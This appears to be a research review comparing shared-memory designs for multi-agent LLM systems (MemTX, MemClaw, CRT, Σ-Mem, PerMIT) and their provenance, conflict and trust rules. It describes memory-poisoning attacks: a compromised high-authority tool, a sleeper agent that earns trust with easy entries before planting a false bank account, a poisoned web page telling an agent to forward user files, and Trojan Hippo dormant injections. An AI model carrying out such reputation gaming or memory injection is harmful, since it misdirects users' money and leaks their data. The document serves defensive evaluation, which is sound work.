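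PlanFence requires complete and honest links, honest owners of the data, and an application that declares the right inputs. It checks only whether a decision is up to date, and in a control test where nothing changed, two of 30 recorded decisions were still wrong. When relevant inputs changed twice a second and replanning took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions.

### Order 841

MemTX also uses links between records, but it follows them in the other direction, from a bad record to everything that agents derived from it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, illustrate the system with a customer-support agent that must decide whether order 841 qualifies for a refund. (Several of the same researchers later wrote the benchmark that tested A-MemGuard as a filter on new entries.)

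The agent calls a lookup tool, which reports that the order is eligible. A conventional memory would store this as a fact, but in MemTX the agent "stages" it as a tentative record. Along with the claim, the record holds the claim's source, the source's authority (a number up to 1), the writer's confidence, who may read the record, how long it is valid, and which records it came from.

A record can progress through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. It becomes action-safe only if it passes the checks in a transaction meant to have effects outside the system, such as paying a refund. A record can also enter one of three side states: quarantined, superseded or revoked. A quarantined record has failed a check but may be reconsidered, a superseded record has been replaced by another value, and a revoked record can never be reinstated.

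Each transaction has one of four risk levels, and the level determines which record states its agent can read. Other agents don't normally see a tentative record, so they can't mistake it for a fact. The harness, the ordinary program that runs the agents and gives them tools, sets the risk level. Agents have no tool for changing it, so a compromised agent cannot label a refund as low-risk.

### Four checks at the commit

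When the agent asks to commit the record about order 841, MemTX applies four checks in order:

1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9. User input, system input and highly trusted tools are in that top band.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the period for which the record is valid.
3. **Conflict.** MemTX looks for another record about the same property of the same thing, such as order 841's eligibility. If the two apply to different periods, it keeps both. If the other record was committed after this transaction took its snapshot, the new one is a late write and MemTX aborts it. Otherwise the source with higher authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a person. This check also rejects records derived from a revoked one, and records that would show private information to a wider audience.
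4. **Dependencies.** MemTX rejects the record if anything it was derived from, however far back, is awaiting revocation.

The order of the rules in the conflict check matters for customer 118. Agent A took its snapshot at version 6, and B committed the Bristol address after that. MemTX therefore aborts A's write of the Leeds address, even if A has the higher authority. This protects the correction, at least on A's first attempt.

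The checks are weaker against a false claim when nothing conflicts with it. Suppose an agent stages the claim that Alice works in San Francisco and reports very high confidence, as in the earlier example. If the store has no record of her workplace, the claim can pass all four checks. The confidence threshold also had no measurable effect in the tests. In scripted runs with no language model, removing the evidence check changed none of the task results and only increased the conflict check's workload.

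### The gate and the repair

Before any irreversible tool call, MemTX applies a second set of conditions. The call can go ahead only if

- no tentative record outside the transaction's snapshot is waiting for a decision, and
- in a transaction at the highest risk level, the snapshot contains at least one action-safe record.

The support agent therefore has to commit or abandon its claim about order 841 before it can pay the refund. The first condition also covers other agents' drafts, so as the rule is written, a hostile agent could hold up every refund by always keeping a draft open.

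The second condition is weaker than it sounds because the action-safe record doesn't have to be about the action. For a refund on order 841, a verified record of the shop's opening hours would satisfy the condition. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main tests with language models used only lower risk levels, where the condition doesn't apply. In extra runs, they put every transaction at the highest risk level, which made little difference when the store already held action-safe records, except on the weakest model. When the store held none, MemTX solved between 13 and 17 fewer of the 56 hard cases.

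Suppose the lookup tool was wrong and an agent revokes the record about order 841. MemTX then follows the links to everything derived from that record. It revokes derived beliefs, and it quarantines summaries, profiles and copies so that agents can rebuild them from sound sources. If an agent has taken a reversible action, MemTX logs that someone must compensate for it. If the agent has already paid the refund, MemTX records the payment as a "leaked" effect.

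The repair is mostly record-keeping, since MemTX doesn't carry out the compensation or recover the money. MemTX also revokes a derived belief even if another good source supports it, so agents may have to re-establish some true facts.

### Five and a half million states

Li and colleagues claim three properties for the protocol:

- An irreversible call runs if and only if it meets the gate's conditions.
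- After a retraction, nothing derived from the retracted record remains active, and every derived action has a log entry.
- No committed or action-safe record descends from a revoked one.

They tested these properties on 10,000 random sequences of operations. They also had a program check every possible state of a small version of the system, with up to four records, up to three simultaneous transactions, up to ten steps, two of the four risk levels and two of the six record types. The program checked 5,530,160 states and found no violations.

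This is good evidence about the code, partly because the checking exposed a bug in which an aborted transaction failed to trigger some of the repairs. Li and colleagues fixed the bug. But the search does not rule out an error that appears only with a fifth record or an eleventh step. The properties also concern only how MemTX handles records, so a store in which every record is false could satisfy all three. The second and third properties also depend on the recorded links. If an agent copies a claim without recording where it came from, MemTX does not count the copy as a descendant.

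### Tests on 90 cases and 56 harder ones

No existing benchmark covered late writes, retractions and irreversible actions together, so Li and colleagues built their own. The main suite has 90 cases covering six problems: corrupted tool results, late writes, agents reading drafts, conflicting claims, private information reaching a wider audience, and retractions that affect later records. Each problem has ten traps and five controls, in which the agent should go ahead. The second suite has 16 controls and 40 traps, most of which combine several problems. Li and colleagues grade the results with fixed rules rather than a language model.

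The MemTX paper compares MemTX with reimplementations of five published systems, including Khan's. It also tests three stronger competitors, each made by adding one MemTX feature to an existing system. The best of these was usually Cordon, which puts tool calls into transactions, with MemTX's cascading revocation added. The table gives the share of cases each system passed.

| Model | 90 cases, MemTX | 90 cases, Cordon with revocation | 56 hard cases, MemTX | 56 hard cases, Cordon with revocation |
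|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.956 | 0.822 | 0.875 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.811 | 0.678 | 0.518 | 0.393 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.922 | 0.811 | 0.911 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.929 | 0.768 |

On GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX passed 68 of the 90 cases and its competitor passed 70, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the hard cases, MemTX passed 52, including all 43 that the competitor passed. A capable model may avoid a single problem without help from the memory system but struggle when two occur together.

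Li and colleagues also fed each system's committed beliefs into 24 refund episodes and counted how often an agent took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. This never happened with MemTX on any of the five models, but it happened in 12.5% to 50% of episodes with the other systems. On GPT-5.5, where the scores on the main suite were nearly equal, Cordon with revocation caused harm in a quarter of the episodes and completed half of them correctly, while MemTX completed them all correctly. MemTX used up to 9% more tokens per case than Cordon with revocation.

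These results favour MemTX partly by design. The team that built it also chose the problems, wrote the cases and reimplemented most of the competitors. They designed each kind of trap in the hard suite to require a particular MemTX component, so a system without that component is bound to fail. The suites therefore show that the components work as intended, but not how often these problems occur in practice or how MemTX compares with other systems on problems its designers did not think of.

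Removing the conflict check, the privacy rule or the cascading repair lowered MemTX's score on the main suite by about 11 percentage points. Removing the action gate made no visible difference on that suite, but MemTX then failed every hard case in which an agent could act on a stale write.

### Copying without naming the source

One trap in the main suite involves a loan applicant whose credit history and bank statements are private to the underwriting team. An analyst agent reads them and drafts an assessment. Another agent then prepares a risk score for an outside investor, lists the two private records as the score's sources, and tries to share it. Each step seems reasonable, but MemTX compares the score's audience with the sources' audience and blocks the commit.

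In one group of hard cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every system failed all of these cases on every model. On GPT-5.5, MemTX failed them because the model copied the content without declaring its source, which left no link to check. The four hard cases that MemTX failed on GPT-5.5 were all of this kind. The strictest risk level didn't help, because any action-safe record satisfied the gate, even an unrelated one.

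This can happen without hostile agents, and it may be common. In their later benchmark, Li and colleagues told agents to declare any shared belief that a new claim relied on. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B proposed 78 claims and declared no shared beliefs. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 declared a shared belief for 189 of about 500 claims.

A missing link does more than expose private information. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) traces each record *r* to its original sources with a simple rule:

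- If *r* has no recorded parents, Roots(r) = {r}.
- Otherwise, Roots(r) is the combined set of its parents' roots.

By this rule, five summaries of one email have a single root and count as one source. If an agent leaves out the link for one summary, that summary becomes its own root and looks like independent confirmation. The paper therefore says the system has to trust that the links are complete. In MemTX, the missing link would also leave the summary in place after someone revoked the email.

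The obvious remedy is to have a program record the links. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), the memory system links each new entry to the memories the agent retrieved and the sources it could see. Only agents allowed to read all of those sources can read the new entry. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) goes further by never letting a model write a source identifier and by holding back any output with incomplete provenance.

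Automatic links are safer but less precise, since an agent may see ten records and use only one. The new entry then inherits the privacy restrictions of all ten, and in a system like MemTX, revoking any of those records would remove the entry. The links can also miss information that reaches the agent by a route the program doesn't monitor.

### The stale write that comes back

The other failure undoes the protection for customer 118's new address. MemTX correctly aborts agent A's attempt to write Leeds because B committed Bristol after A took its snapshot. A receives an error and, as agents usually do, retries. Its new transaction starts from a snapshot that already contains Bristol, so under MemTX's rule A's write is no longer late. Leeds then replaces Bristol if A's source has more authority than B's.

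On three of the five models, every system, including MemTX, failed to keep out the stale value in all the cases of this kind. On GPT-5.5, MemTX handled them all correctly. The main scores in the table above do not show this failure because the grader could still count the task as a success when the stale value survived.

The problem is that MemTX dates a write by its transaction, not by the evidence behind it, and A's evidence is no newer on the second attempt. If the Leeds entry kept a link to version 6 of the profile, a check like PlanFence's would find that version 6 was out of date, however many times A tried again. But A or the harness would still have to record the link. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about both failures and say the main open problem is keeping provenance with content until an agent acts on it.

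### What a dishonest writer with high authority could do

MemTX trusts the authority assigned to each source, the links that agents declare, and the harness, but it does not trust agents to decide when a claim is ready to act on. The harness must also correctly label tools as reversible or irreversible. MemTX fixes these labels in advance, even though a payment that an agent can cancel at noon may be final by evening.

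Authority is the most dangerous of these to get wrong. Suppose an attacker takes over the order-lookup tool, which has an authority of 0.95. Its false claims skip the confidence threshold and replace true records from lower-ranked sources. If a support agent later learns from the customer that order 841 was not eligible and tries to correct the record, MemTX aborts the correction because the agent ranks below the tool. The false claim can become action-safe, and the refund can go through without breaking any rule.

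The attacker could also leave out links, so that revoking one false record would not affect its copies. If the compromised source had permission to revoke records, it could remove a true one along with everything derived from it. The rule against late writes would only delay such a writer, since it could try again.

The later benchmark gives some idea of the risk, although it tested a simpler rule than MemTX's, one that accepted only claims backed by an authoritative source. Agents that relied on the memory never repeated a false claim when it came with a reworded copy of itself labelled as web text, but they repeated the claim 70% of the time when Li and colleagues relabelled the copy as an official register document.

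## Ranking writers by role, source and track record

A store can also settle disagreements by rank, so that agents need not debate or vote on every entry. MemTX partly does this, since its conflict check favours the source with more authority. Three other systems from 2026 rank writers in different ways. MemClaw gives each agent an access level and lets the newest accepted write replace older ones. The Conflict Resolution Tracer scores each claim on its age, evidence and writer's record. Σ-Mem tracks how often each agent has been right on each kind of task.

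### MemClaw: permissions and the newest write

MemClaw divides a customer's agents into groups called fleets and gives each agent a trust level. At level 0 an agent can only read. At level 1 it can also write within its own fleet, at level 2 it can read other fleets' entries, and at level 3 it can write to those fleets. The level sets an agent's permissions and does not measure how often the agent is right.

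Each entry also has a scope, which may be one agent, one fleet or the whole account. If a new entry gives a different value for a property that can have only one, MemClaw marks the older entry as out of date and links the two. It records who wrote each entry and which entries it came from. Margalit and colleagues tested these functions on the live service with their own program, ArgusFleet:

| Function | Test | Result |
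|---|---|---|
| Scope | 24 agents in four fleets each searched for eight secrets | Search exposed a secret in 72 of 164 cases where it should not have, and missed one in 4 of 28 where it should have found it |
| Time | The program wrote 200 pairs of contradictory facts | The newer entry replaced the older in all 90 pairs where the service accepted both |
| Provenance | The program traced 50 chains of four entries | Every chain led back to the right writers |
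| Propagation | Agents looked for 40 facts that another agent had just written | Agents in the same fleet found them in 117 of 120 searches, and agents in other fleets in none of 80 |

The scope test also showed that an agent at level 1 could fetch another fleet's entry if it knew the entry's identifier, because the program looked up the requesting agent's identity but did not use it. The operator fixed this the next day. In a retest, all 36 such attempts at level 1 failed and all 36 at level 2 succeeded, as intended. The fix gave direct lookups the same filter that search already had, but search had exposed secrets in 44% of the cases where it should have withheld them. That figure is hard to reconcile with the propagation test, in which searches from other fleets found nothing.

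MemClaw's result on the time test is worse if rejected writes are included. Its duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes, mostly as exact duplicates, so a newer entry replaced an older one in only 98 of the 200 cases. In eight of those, the replaced entry came from a different pair about the same fact. MemClaw also checks for contradictions after it commits a write. This took up to about six seconds, during which other agents could presumably retrieve both versions.

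Margalit and colleagues built both the service and the tests, used a single customer account and did not compare MemClaw with any other system. But they published the failures and the records behind their figures, and they say an independent test would carry more weight. More importantly, no test checked whether the newer entry was true. The 90 successful replacements show that MemClaw reliably prefers the newest accepted write, and it would do so even if that write were false.

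### The Conflict Resolution Tracer: scoring each side

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a program that sits between the agents and the store and uses no language model. The Conflict Resolution Tracer, or CRT, takes every write through four stages:

1. **Evidence.** CRT scores the claim's best piece of evidence by its type and relevance. Confirmed user input scores up to 1.00, a database record 0.90, a tool's output 0.85, a document 0.75, an agent's own claim 0.30 and unsigned evidence 0.10. CRT stores the agent's stated confidence but never uses it, and it rejects a write that tries to set its own authority.
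2. **Loops and locks.** If the value of an entry keeps flipping back and forth, CRT freezes the entry. Otherwise it locks the entry so that only one agent can write to it at a time, and tells any other agent to try again.
3. **Scoring.** If the new claim contradicts the stored one, CRT scores both.
4. **Commit.** CRT makes the winner active and archives the loser with a record of where each came from.

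The score is a plain average by default:

Ψ = (R + C + T) / 3

R is recency, which starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours unless the operator chooses another period. C is the evidence score and T is trust in the writer. A claim must lead by at least 0.05 to win. If the lead is smaller, the old claim stays active and CRT keeps the new one as pending.

Trust is the share of an agent's past claims that proved correct, and only outcomes judged by someone outside the system count. Each agent has a separate score for each subject area, so a good record in coding gives it no standing in medicine. An agent with no record starts at 0.5, and old scores drift back towards that value:

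T_now = 0.5 + (T_last − 0.5) × 2^(−days/30)

An agent's trust score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after 30 days of inactivity. For high-stakes decisions, CRT uses a more cautious score, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which penalises short records. An agent with a perfect record scores 0.57 after five claims and 0.93 after 50.

Suppose the store says that customer 118 lives in Leeds, and a new support agent reads her email about moving to Bristol. If both pieces of evidence are fully relevant, the scores might be:

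| Claim | Recency | Evidence | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, from a database record two days old | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.683 |
| Bristol, from today's email | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.750 |

Bristol wins by 0.067. If the Leeds record were one day old instead of two, it would score 0.767 and the gap would be 0.017, so Leeds would stay active and the parcel would go there. The outcome depends on when an agent last recorded the old address, which has nothing to do with whether the customer has moved.

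CRT is also meant to stop repetition from counting as evidence. Jlassi and colleagues credit the loop check with this, but the scoring formula probably does more, because a claim's score doesn't rise when other agents repeat it. However, the formula favors recent entries, so a repeated claim can still win if it has a newer date. Suppose Bristol has won, and an agent with a trust of 0.90 then copies Leeds from the same database record and gives it today's date. The copy scores 0.933 and replaces Bristol. The loop check might eventually freeze the entry, but it could do so with the wrong address in place.

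A recent date can also mislead the agents that read a store. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), giving an outdated note a newer date did the most damage with the largest models tested, while making its source look official had little effect on models of any size.

### Fewer mistakes, and far fewer decisions

Jlassi and colleagues compared CRT with a rule that always accepts the latest write. They tested both on rumours from Twitter (PHEME), questions answered from web sources (QACC) and made-up facts about invented people (MSM). All figures are percentages.

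| Test | Decided, CRT | Decided, latest write | Right when decided, CRT | Right when decided, latest write | Right overall, CRT | Right overall, latest write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 73.7 | 100 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| QACC | 20.6 | 89.5 | 42.2 | 38.4 | 8.7 | 34.3 |
| MSM | 57.7 | 96.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 39.9 | 56.8 |

CRT was right slightly more often when it made a decision, but only the gain on the invented facts was statistically significant. With CRT, harmful mistakes, in which a rule picks a wrong claim although the right one was available, fell from 12.2% to 3.9% of decided cases on QACC and from 23.3% to 12.7% on MSM.

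CRT's low error rate on QACC came from leaving most conflicts undecided, not from better judgement. Recency and trust were the same for every claim in that test, so only evidence could separate them. A version of CRT that ignored evidence, and so treated every conflict as a tie, still decided 85 of the 495 cases, presumably because their sources did not disagree. Full CRT decided 102, so it settled only about 17 real conflicts. It got seven right and discarded a correct claim in four others, or 24%. Counted the same way, the latest-write rule discarded a correct claim in 54 of about 358 conflicts, or 15%, though with so few CRT cases the difference may be chance.

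The test on invented facts gives better evidence that track records help. When Jlassi and colleagues set every writer's trust to 0.5, CRT decided only 32.6% of cases, and harmful mistakes rose from 12.7% to 15.5% of them. The trust scores in this test came from earlier cases with known answers, and few real stores could supply that many.

Fixed rules should also give the same result each time. The store always ended in the same state when Jlassi and colleagues replayed writes one by one. When agents submitted the writes all at once, it ended in that state in 30% of runs on one workload and never on two others. No entry was lost, and the runs differed only in which claims were active and which were pending. They consider this a limited drawback, but other agents are likely to act on the active claim.

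They plan to fix a flaw in how CRT handles simultaneous writes, but the 0.05 threshold would still make the result depend on the order in which claims arrive. Suppose three claims score 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68. If they arrive in that order, the second is too close to the first to replace it, but the third is not. If the 0.64 claim arrives first, neither of the other scores is far enough from it to resolve the conflict, so it stays active.

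### Σ-Mem: a running record of who is right

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) stores information about agents instead of facts, for use by a central model that has to choose one answer from several peers. In a shared memory, the same information could help a model choose between contradictory entries by comparing their writers.

Σ-Mem turns each question into a vector φ of length 1, so that similar kinds of question point in similar directions. It also keeps a matrix M for each peer. After the choice, an outside source labels the peer's answer *c*, which is +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the matrix changes as follows:

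M ← γM + ηcφφᵀ

Here γ is the share of the old record that Σ-Mem keeps and η is the weight of one new result. The peer's score on a new question is φᵀMφ. If all the questions are of one kind, the matrix reduces to a single number *s*, and the rule becomes

s ← γs + ηc

Feng and colleagues prove that, apart from the gradual decay, one result can change the strength of the record in any direction by at most η. This bound limits the harm from a wrong label, but it also means that a disastrous answer hurts a peer's record no more than a trivial mistake does.

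A second matrix records which peers tend to be right on the same questions, which should help tell independent support from correlated errors. But Σ-Mem first subtracts the group's average result from each peer's. If every peer is wrong, all the differences are zero and the event adds nothing to the matrix, so the matrix doesn't capture errors that the whole group shares.

The central model can use these records in three ways. It can send a question to the peer with the best score, weight the peers' votes by their scores, or judge each answer itself while Σ-Mem adjusts its internal activity according to the peer's record. Feng and colleagues tested all three on 17,403 questions from six benchmarks, with three peers and five different central models:

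| Method | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| Best single peer | 57.5 |
| Majority vote | 59.1 |
| Sending each question to the peer with the best record | 60.7 |
| Votes weighted by record | 60.9 to 61.0 |
| Central model guided by the records | 59.9 to 61.3 |

Almost all the improvement from weighted voting came from one benchmark, a set of hard reasoning problems called BBH. One peer solved 28.7% of these problems and the other two solved 10.7% and 12.8%, so giving more weight to the best peer helped a lot. On the other five benchmarks, weighted voting and majority voting scored within about 1.2 points of each other.

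Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when a reliable peer becomes unreliable. On questions that the strongest peer had answered correctly and another had not, they swapped the two answers in 50%, 70% or 90% of cases. At 90%, Σ-Mem raised the accuracy of the smallest central model from 46.2% to 71.1%. At 50%, it lowered the accuracy of the four larger models by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Feng and colleagues say this is not a failure, because the memory faithfully reflects an ambiguous history. But an agent that is honest only part of the time could deliberately create such a history and make the central model less accurate than it would be without the record.

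### Fifty easy entries and one lie

Suppose an agent makes 50 small corrections to customer records, such as fixing postcodes, and someone confirms them all. It then writes that customer 118's refunds should go to a new bank account, which belongs to an attacker. The store already holds the correct account, from a week-old database record written by an agent with a trust of 0.90.

MemClaw would accept the lie, because the agent has permission to write and its entry is the newest. The provenance record would identify the writer later, perhaps after the refund had gone out. The near-duplicate filter might reject the entry, but it would be just as likely to reject an honest change of account.

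CRT would compare these scores:

| Claim | Recency | Evidence | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True account, from a week-old database record | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False account, on the agent's word, after 50 correct entries | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| False account, on the word of an agent with no record | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The lie wins because of the agent's track record. If an unknown agent had made the same claim, the scores would have been too close to decide between the two accounts, and the true one would have stayed active. Using the more cautious trust figure of 0.93 would not prevent the error, since the lie would still score 0.74.

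CRT would catch the lie if the operator had put postcodes and payments in separate subject areas, because the agent's trust score for payments would then be only 0.50. *AgentReputation* (2026) recommends the same kind of separation, so that skill at debugging does not count as reliability in security audits. CRT would also catch the lie if recency halved every 30 days instead of every 24 hours, because the true account would then score 0.88. The 24-hour default suits fast-changing facts but makes stable ones, such as bank details, much easier to overwrite.

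With illustrative values of γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, Σ-Mem gives the agent a score of 0.995 after 50 correct entries of one kind. Two honest peers that are each right 70% of the time have scores of about 0.4 each. If both name the true account, the weighted vote is 0.8 against 0.995, and the lie wins. An ordinary majority vote would have rejected the lie by two to one. Σ-Mem would get the right answer if a third honest peer took part, if its vectors clearly separated payments from postcodes, or perhaps if the central model had seen the database record.

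So none of the three reliably catches the lie, although CRT has the best chance of holding it back without help from other agents. If the lie is exposed later, the penalty is small. The liar's trust score falls from 1.00 to 0.98 in CRT. In Σ-Mem it falls to about 0.80 and passes 0.90 again after seven correct entries. Both systems apply the same penalty to a lie used to steal a refund as to a mistyped postcode.

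### Reputations built to be abused

An attacker could deliberately build up trust before writing false entries. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) tested a "sleeper" agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory entries. Over the next 100 operations, its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, while honest agents ended at 0.945. Trust scoring works against an agent that keeps lying, but the score falls only as bad results accumulate, so the first few false entries are written with almost full trust.

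*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in a group vote. Ten agents must find the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three liars with excellent records give (3, 1). If votes are weighted by past performance, the liars win when their average weight is more than 7/3 times that of the honest agents.

MiniRep therefore examines the current answer as well as the agent's record. It compares the answers with one another, has a small language model judge whether each is correct, and limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. When three of the ten agents were hostile, it scored 62.0% on mathematics problems, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. It led by almost as much without an attack, 66.8% to 59.3%, so most of its advantage may come from picking better answers in general rather than from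 resisting attackers.

Zhang and colleagues also ran eight tests on programming tasks in which agents built up a reputation before attacking. MiniRep beat the best alternative by one to three points in five tests, tied in two and lost in one. All the methods chose between programs partly by running them on example inputs, which probably explains why the attacks did so little damage to any of them. A false postcode or bank account can't be tested like this unless the store can reach an outside source.

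In public reputation systems, an attacker may be able to gain a good reputation without doing any good work. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries where agents can rate one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied its use on three blockchains and found that ratings were rarely tied to a verifiable interaction. Removing ratings from suspected fake identities left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no valid feedback. *AgentValve* (2026) cites the same research as finding that one top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 out of 100.

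### What fixed rules are good for

CRT and MemClaw still have advantages over a debate. A confident tone has no effect on their results, as with EquiMem's score, and an operator can recompute any CRT decision from its three scores. The rules also need little computation. CRT made no calls to a language model, and its writes averaged between 0.5 and 0.84 seconds in tests with many simultaneous writes. If a rule gives a bad result, the operator can find the number responsible and change it, which is much harder with a language model's verdict.

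But an attacker can use a predictable rule to work out in advance how many easy entries it must write before a lie will be accepted. The scores in both CRT and Σ-Mem also depend on how accurately past entries were judged. If the judge is wrong, or checks only the easy entries because those are quick to confirm, a repeatable calculation will keep promoting the wrong agent.

*AgentValve* points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer puts at risk by relying on it. The same is true of a shared memory that uses one trust score for both postcodes and bank accounts. An operator could require a minimum evidence score for entries that affect payments. A minimum of 0.75 would have blocked the false bank account, which scored 0.30, however good the agent's record. An attacker could still reach 0.75 with a forged document, but the forgery would have to deceive the evidence check,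 and the 50 easy entries would not help with that.

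## Confirming exact content and pooling endorsements: PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that trusts text only if the user typed it or someone confirmed it at a checkpoint called the gate. Unlike CRT, it doesn't score evidence or writers. A "trusted" entry is one that somebody has authorised the agent to use, and it may still be false.

### An agent that cannot read untrusted notes

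PerMIT divides the work between two language models. The protected agent talks to the user, makes plans and calls tools, but it can't read untrusted text. The quarantined reader searches the untrusted part of the memory and can't call the agent's tools. When the store is too large to read at once, it writes short programs to search it. As in MemTX, the harness is an ordinary program, and it passes messages between the two models. Simon Willison, a programmer, proposed a similar split between a planning model and a reading model in 2023, and Jiang and colleagues extend it to persistent memory.

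When the reader finds something, the protected agent receives only an opaque handle, a label such as h₃ that stands for the text without revealing it. The agent can pass the handle to a tool, but before the tool runs, the harness opens the handle and shows the exact contents at the gate, where the user, a language model or both decide whether to accept them.

The agent has seven memory operations:

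| Operation | What it does | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| write | Stores a note that the agent composed | An acknowledgement |
| recall | Fetches an entry | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| fill | Has the reader search untrusted memory | A handle, even if the search found nothing |
| crystallize | Has the reader summarise untrusted memory | A handle to the summary, which stays untrusted |
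| display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
| confirm | Asks for approval of exact text for one tool, or for the agent to read | The decision and, after an acceptance, readable text |
| evict | Deletes one of the user's entries | An acknowledgement |

All tool output, including web pages, emails and error messages, enters the memory as untrusted, as does text that the user pastes. The agent can read its own notes but can't use them to authorise anything. A sensitive tool, such as one that sends email, accepts written-out text only if it exactly matches something the user typed or something already confirmed for that tool.

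A handle always triggers the gate, even if the hidden text matches an approved value. Otherwise the agent could learn something about the hidden text from whether the gate appeared. An empty search returns an ordinary handle for the same reason.

### One poisoned web page

Jiang and colleagues trace an attack through these operations:

1. The user types the name and phone number of a dentist, Dr. Lee, and the harness stores them as trusted.
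2. The agent searches the web for the dentist. One page contains a planted instruction to forward the user's saved files to an attacker. The harness stores the page as untrusted, and the agent receives only an acknowledgement.
3. The agent calls crystallize to make notes about the dentist. The reader's summary may include the planted instruction, but the agent sees only the handle h₂.
4. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email Dr. Lee's number to the user's sister and types the sister's address.
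5. The agent calls fill to find the number and receives h₃.
6. The agent calls the email tool with the sister's address and h₃ as the message. The address passes because the user typed it, but h₃ triggers the gate.

The gate shows the verifier (the person or model that decides) the exact message, its source, the tool and the user's request. If the message is the planted instruction, the verifier can reject it, and no email goes out. If it is the phone number and the verifier accepts it, the harness makes a new trusted copy for use with the email tool. The agent can then read the number and email it again without another confirmation, but using it with a different sensitive tool requires one.

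The agent never reads the planted instruction, so it has no reason to forward any files. But if the page had given a wrong phone number instead, the number would have gone through the same steps and looked just like a correct one at the gate. A verifier who accepted it would have authorised a false entry without breaking any of PerMIT's rules.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem, Action Integrity, covers the values that reach sensitive tools. The user must have typed each value or confirmed it for that particular tool. Let T be the set of values the user has typed so far, and C the set of pairs (value, tool) the user has confirmed. Whenever a sensitive tool *t* receives a value *v*,

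v ∈ T or (v, t) ∈ C

This holds no matter how the agent, the reader and the attacker behave, as long as the harness follows its rules and each confirmation reflects what the user intends.

The theorem doesn't cover the decision to call a tool. A call to a tool that takes no values, such as a command to cancel all orders, satisfies it automatically. A confirmation covers only a value and a tool, not the rest of the transaction. Suppose a manager confirms a bank account for the refund tool because customer 204 uses that account. The agent could later send customer 118's refund to the same account without another confirmation, and Action Integrity would still hold.

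The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, limits how hidden content can influence the agent. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same trusted memory, typed input and random choices but different untrusted content. Let DT be the display transcript, a record of everything the system showed for review and every decision made about it. Let Beh be the agent's behaviour, meaning its memory operations, tool calls and replies. Then

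DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

If two runs have the same displays and decisions, the agent behaved the same in both. Suppose the dentist's page contains the planted instruction in only one run, and h₃ holds the same phone number in both. If the displays match throughout, the instruction cannot have affected the agent. If the agent behaves differently, the transcripts must differ somewhere, and an investigator can start from that difference.

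An attacker can still influence the agent through text that someone sees and approves. For example, a user might let the agent read a persuasive but false note, which could change the agent's plans.

### What Lean checked, and what it could not

Jiang and colleagues verified both theorems for the single-user core in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. These proofs cover runs of any length, whereas the exhaustive check of MemTX stopped at ten steps. They proved other parts only on paper, including the shared memory described below and its probability formulas.

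The proofs assume that the harness labels every source correctly, never alters a stored entry, and displays exactly the text that will be used. Action Integrity also assumes that an acceptance means the user wants that exact value to go to that tool. A language model at the gate may accept something the user doesn't want, and the proof doesn't limit how often this happens.

A real harness may also differ from the one in the proof. Jiang and colleagues found such a gap in a rival defence. Its policy of blocking outgoing email after the agent had read untrusted text was sound, but the program didn't enforce it. The search tool marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program, while the email tool checked another part. With GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded on each of two memory systems.

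### Twenty attacks on each setup

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that stay dormant between sessions. The attacker uses a harmless-looking source, such as an email, to plant an instruction in the agent's long-term memory. The instruction is to send the user's information to the attacker when the user later discusses a sensitive subject such as health or tax.

Jiang and colleagues put these instructions in PerMIT's untrusted memory and ran a later session. They also tried to pass the attacker's address directly from the reader to the email tool. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the average score on ordinary tasks.

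| System | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search, no defence | 0 / 86 | 10 / 73 | 80 / 68 | 20 / 99 |
| Vector search with A-MemGuard | 0 / 61 | 15 / 73 | 70 / 66 | 25 / 84 |
| Vector search with a language-model auditor | 0 / 72 | 5 / 72 | 0 / 68 | 0 / 92 |
| PerMIT, accepting everything at the gate | 0 / 97 | 10 / 93 | 10 / 91 | 0 / 89 |
| PerMIT, agent's own model at the gate | 0 / 93 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 91 | 0 / 83 |
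| PerMIT, small Qwen model (4B) at the gate | 0 / 83 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 84 |

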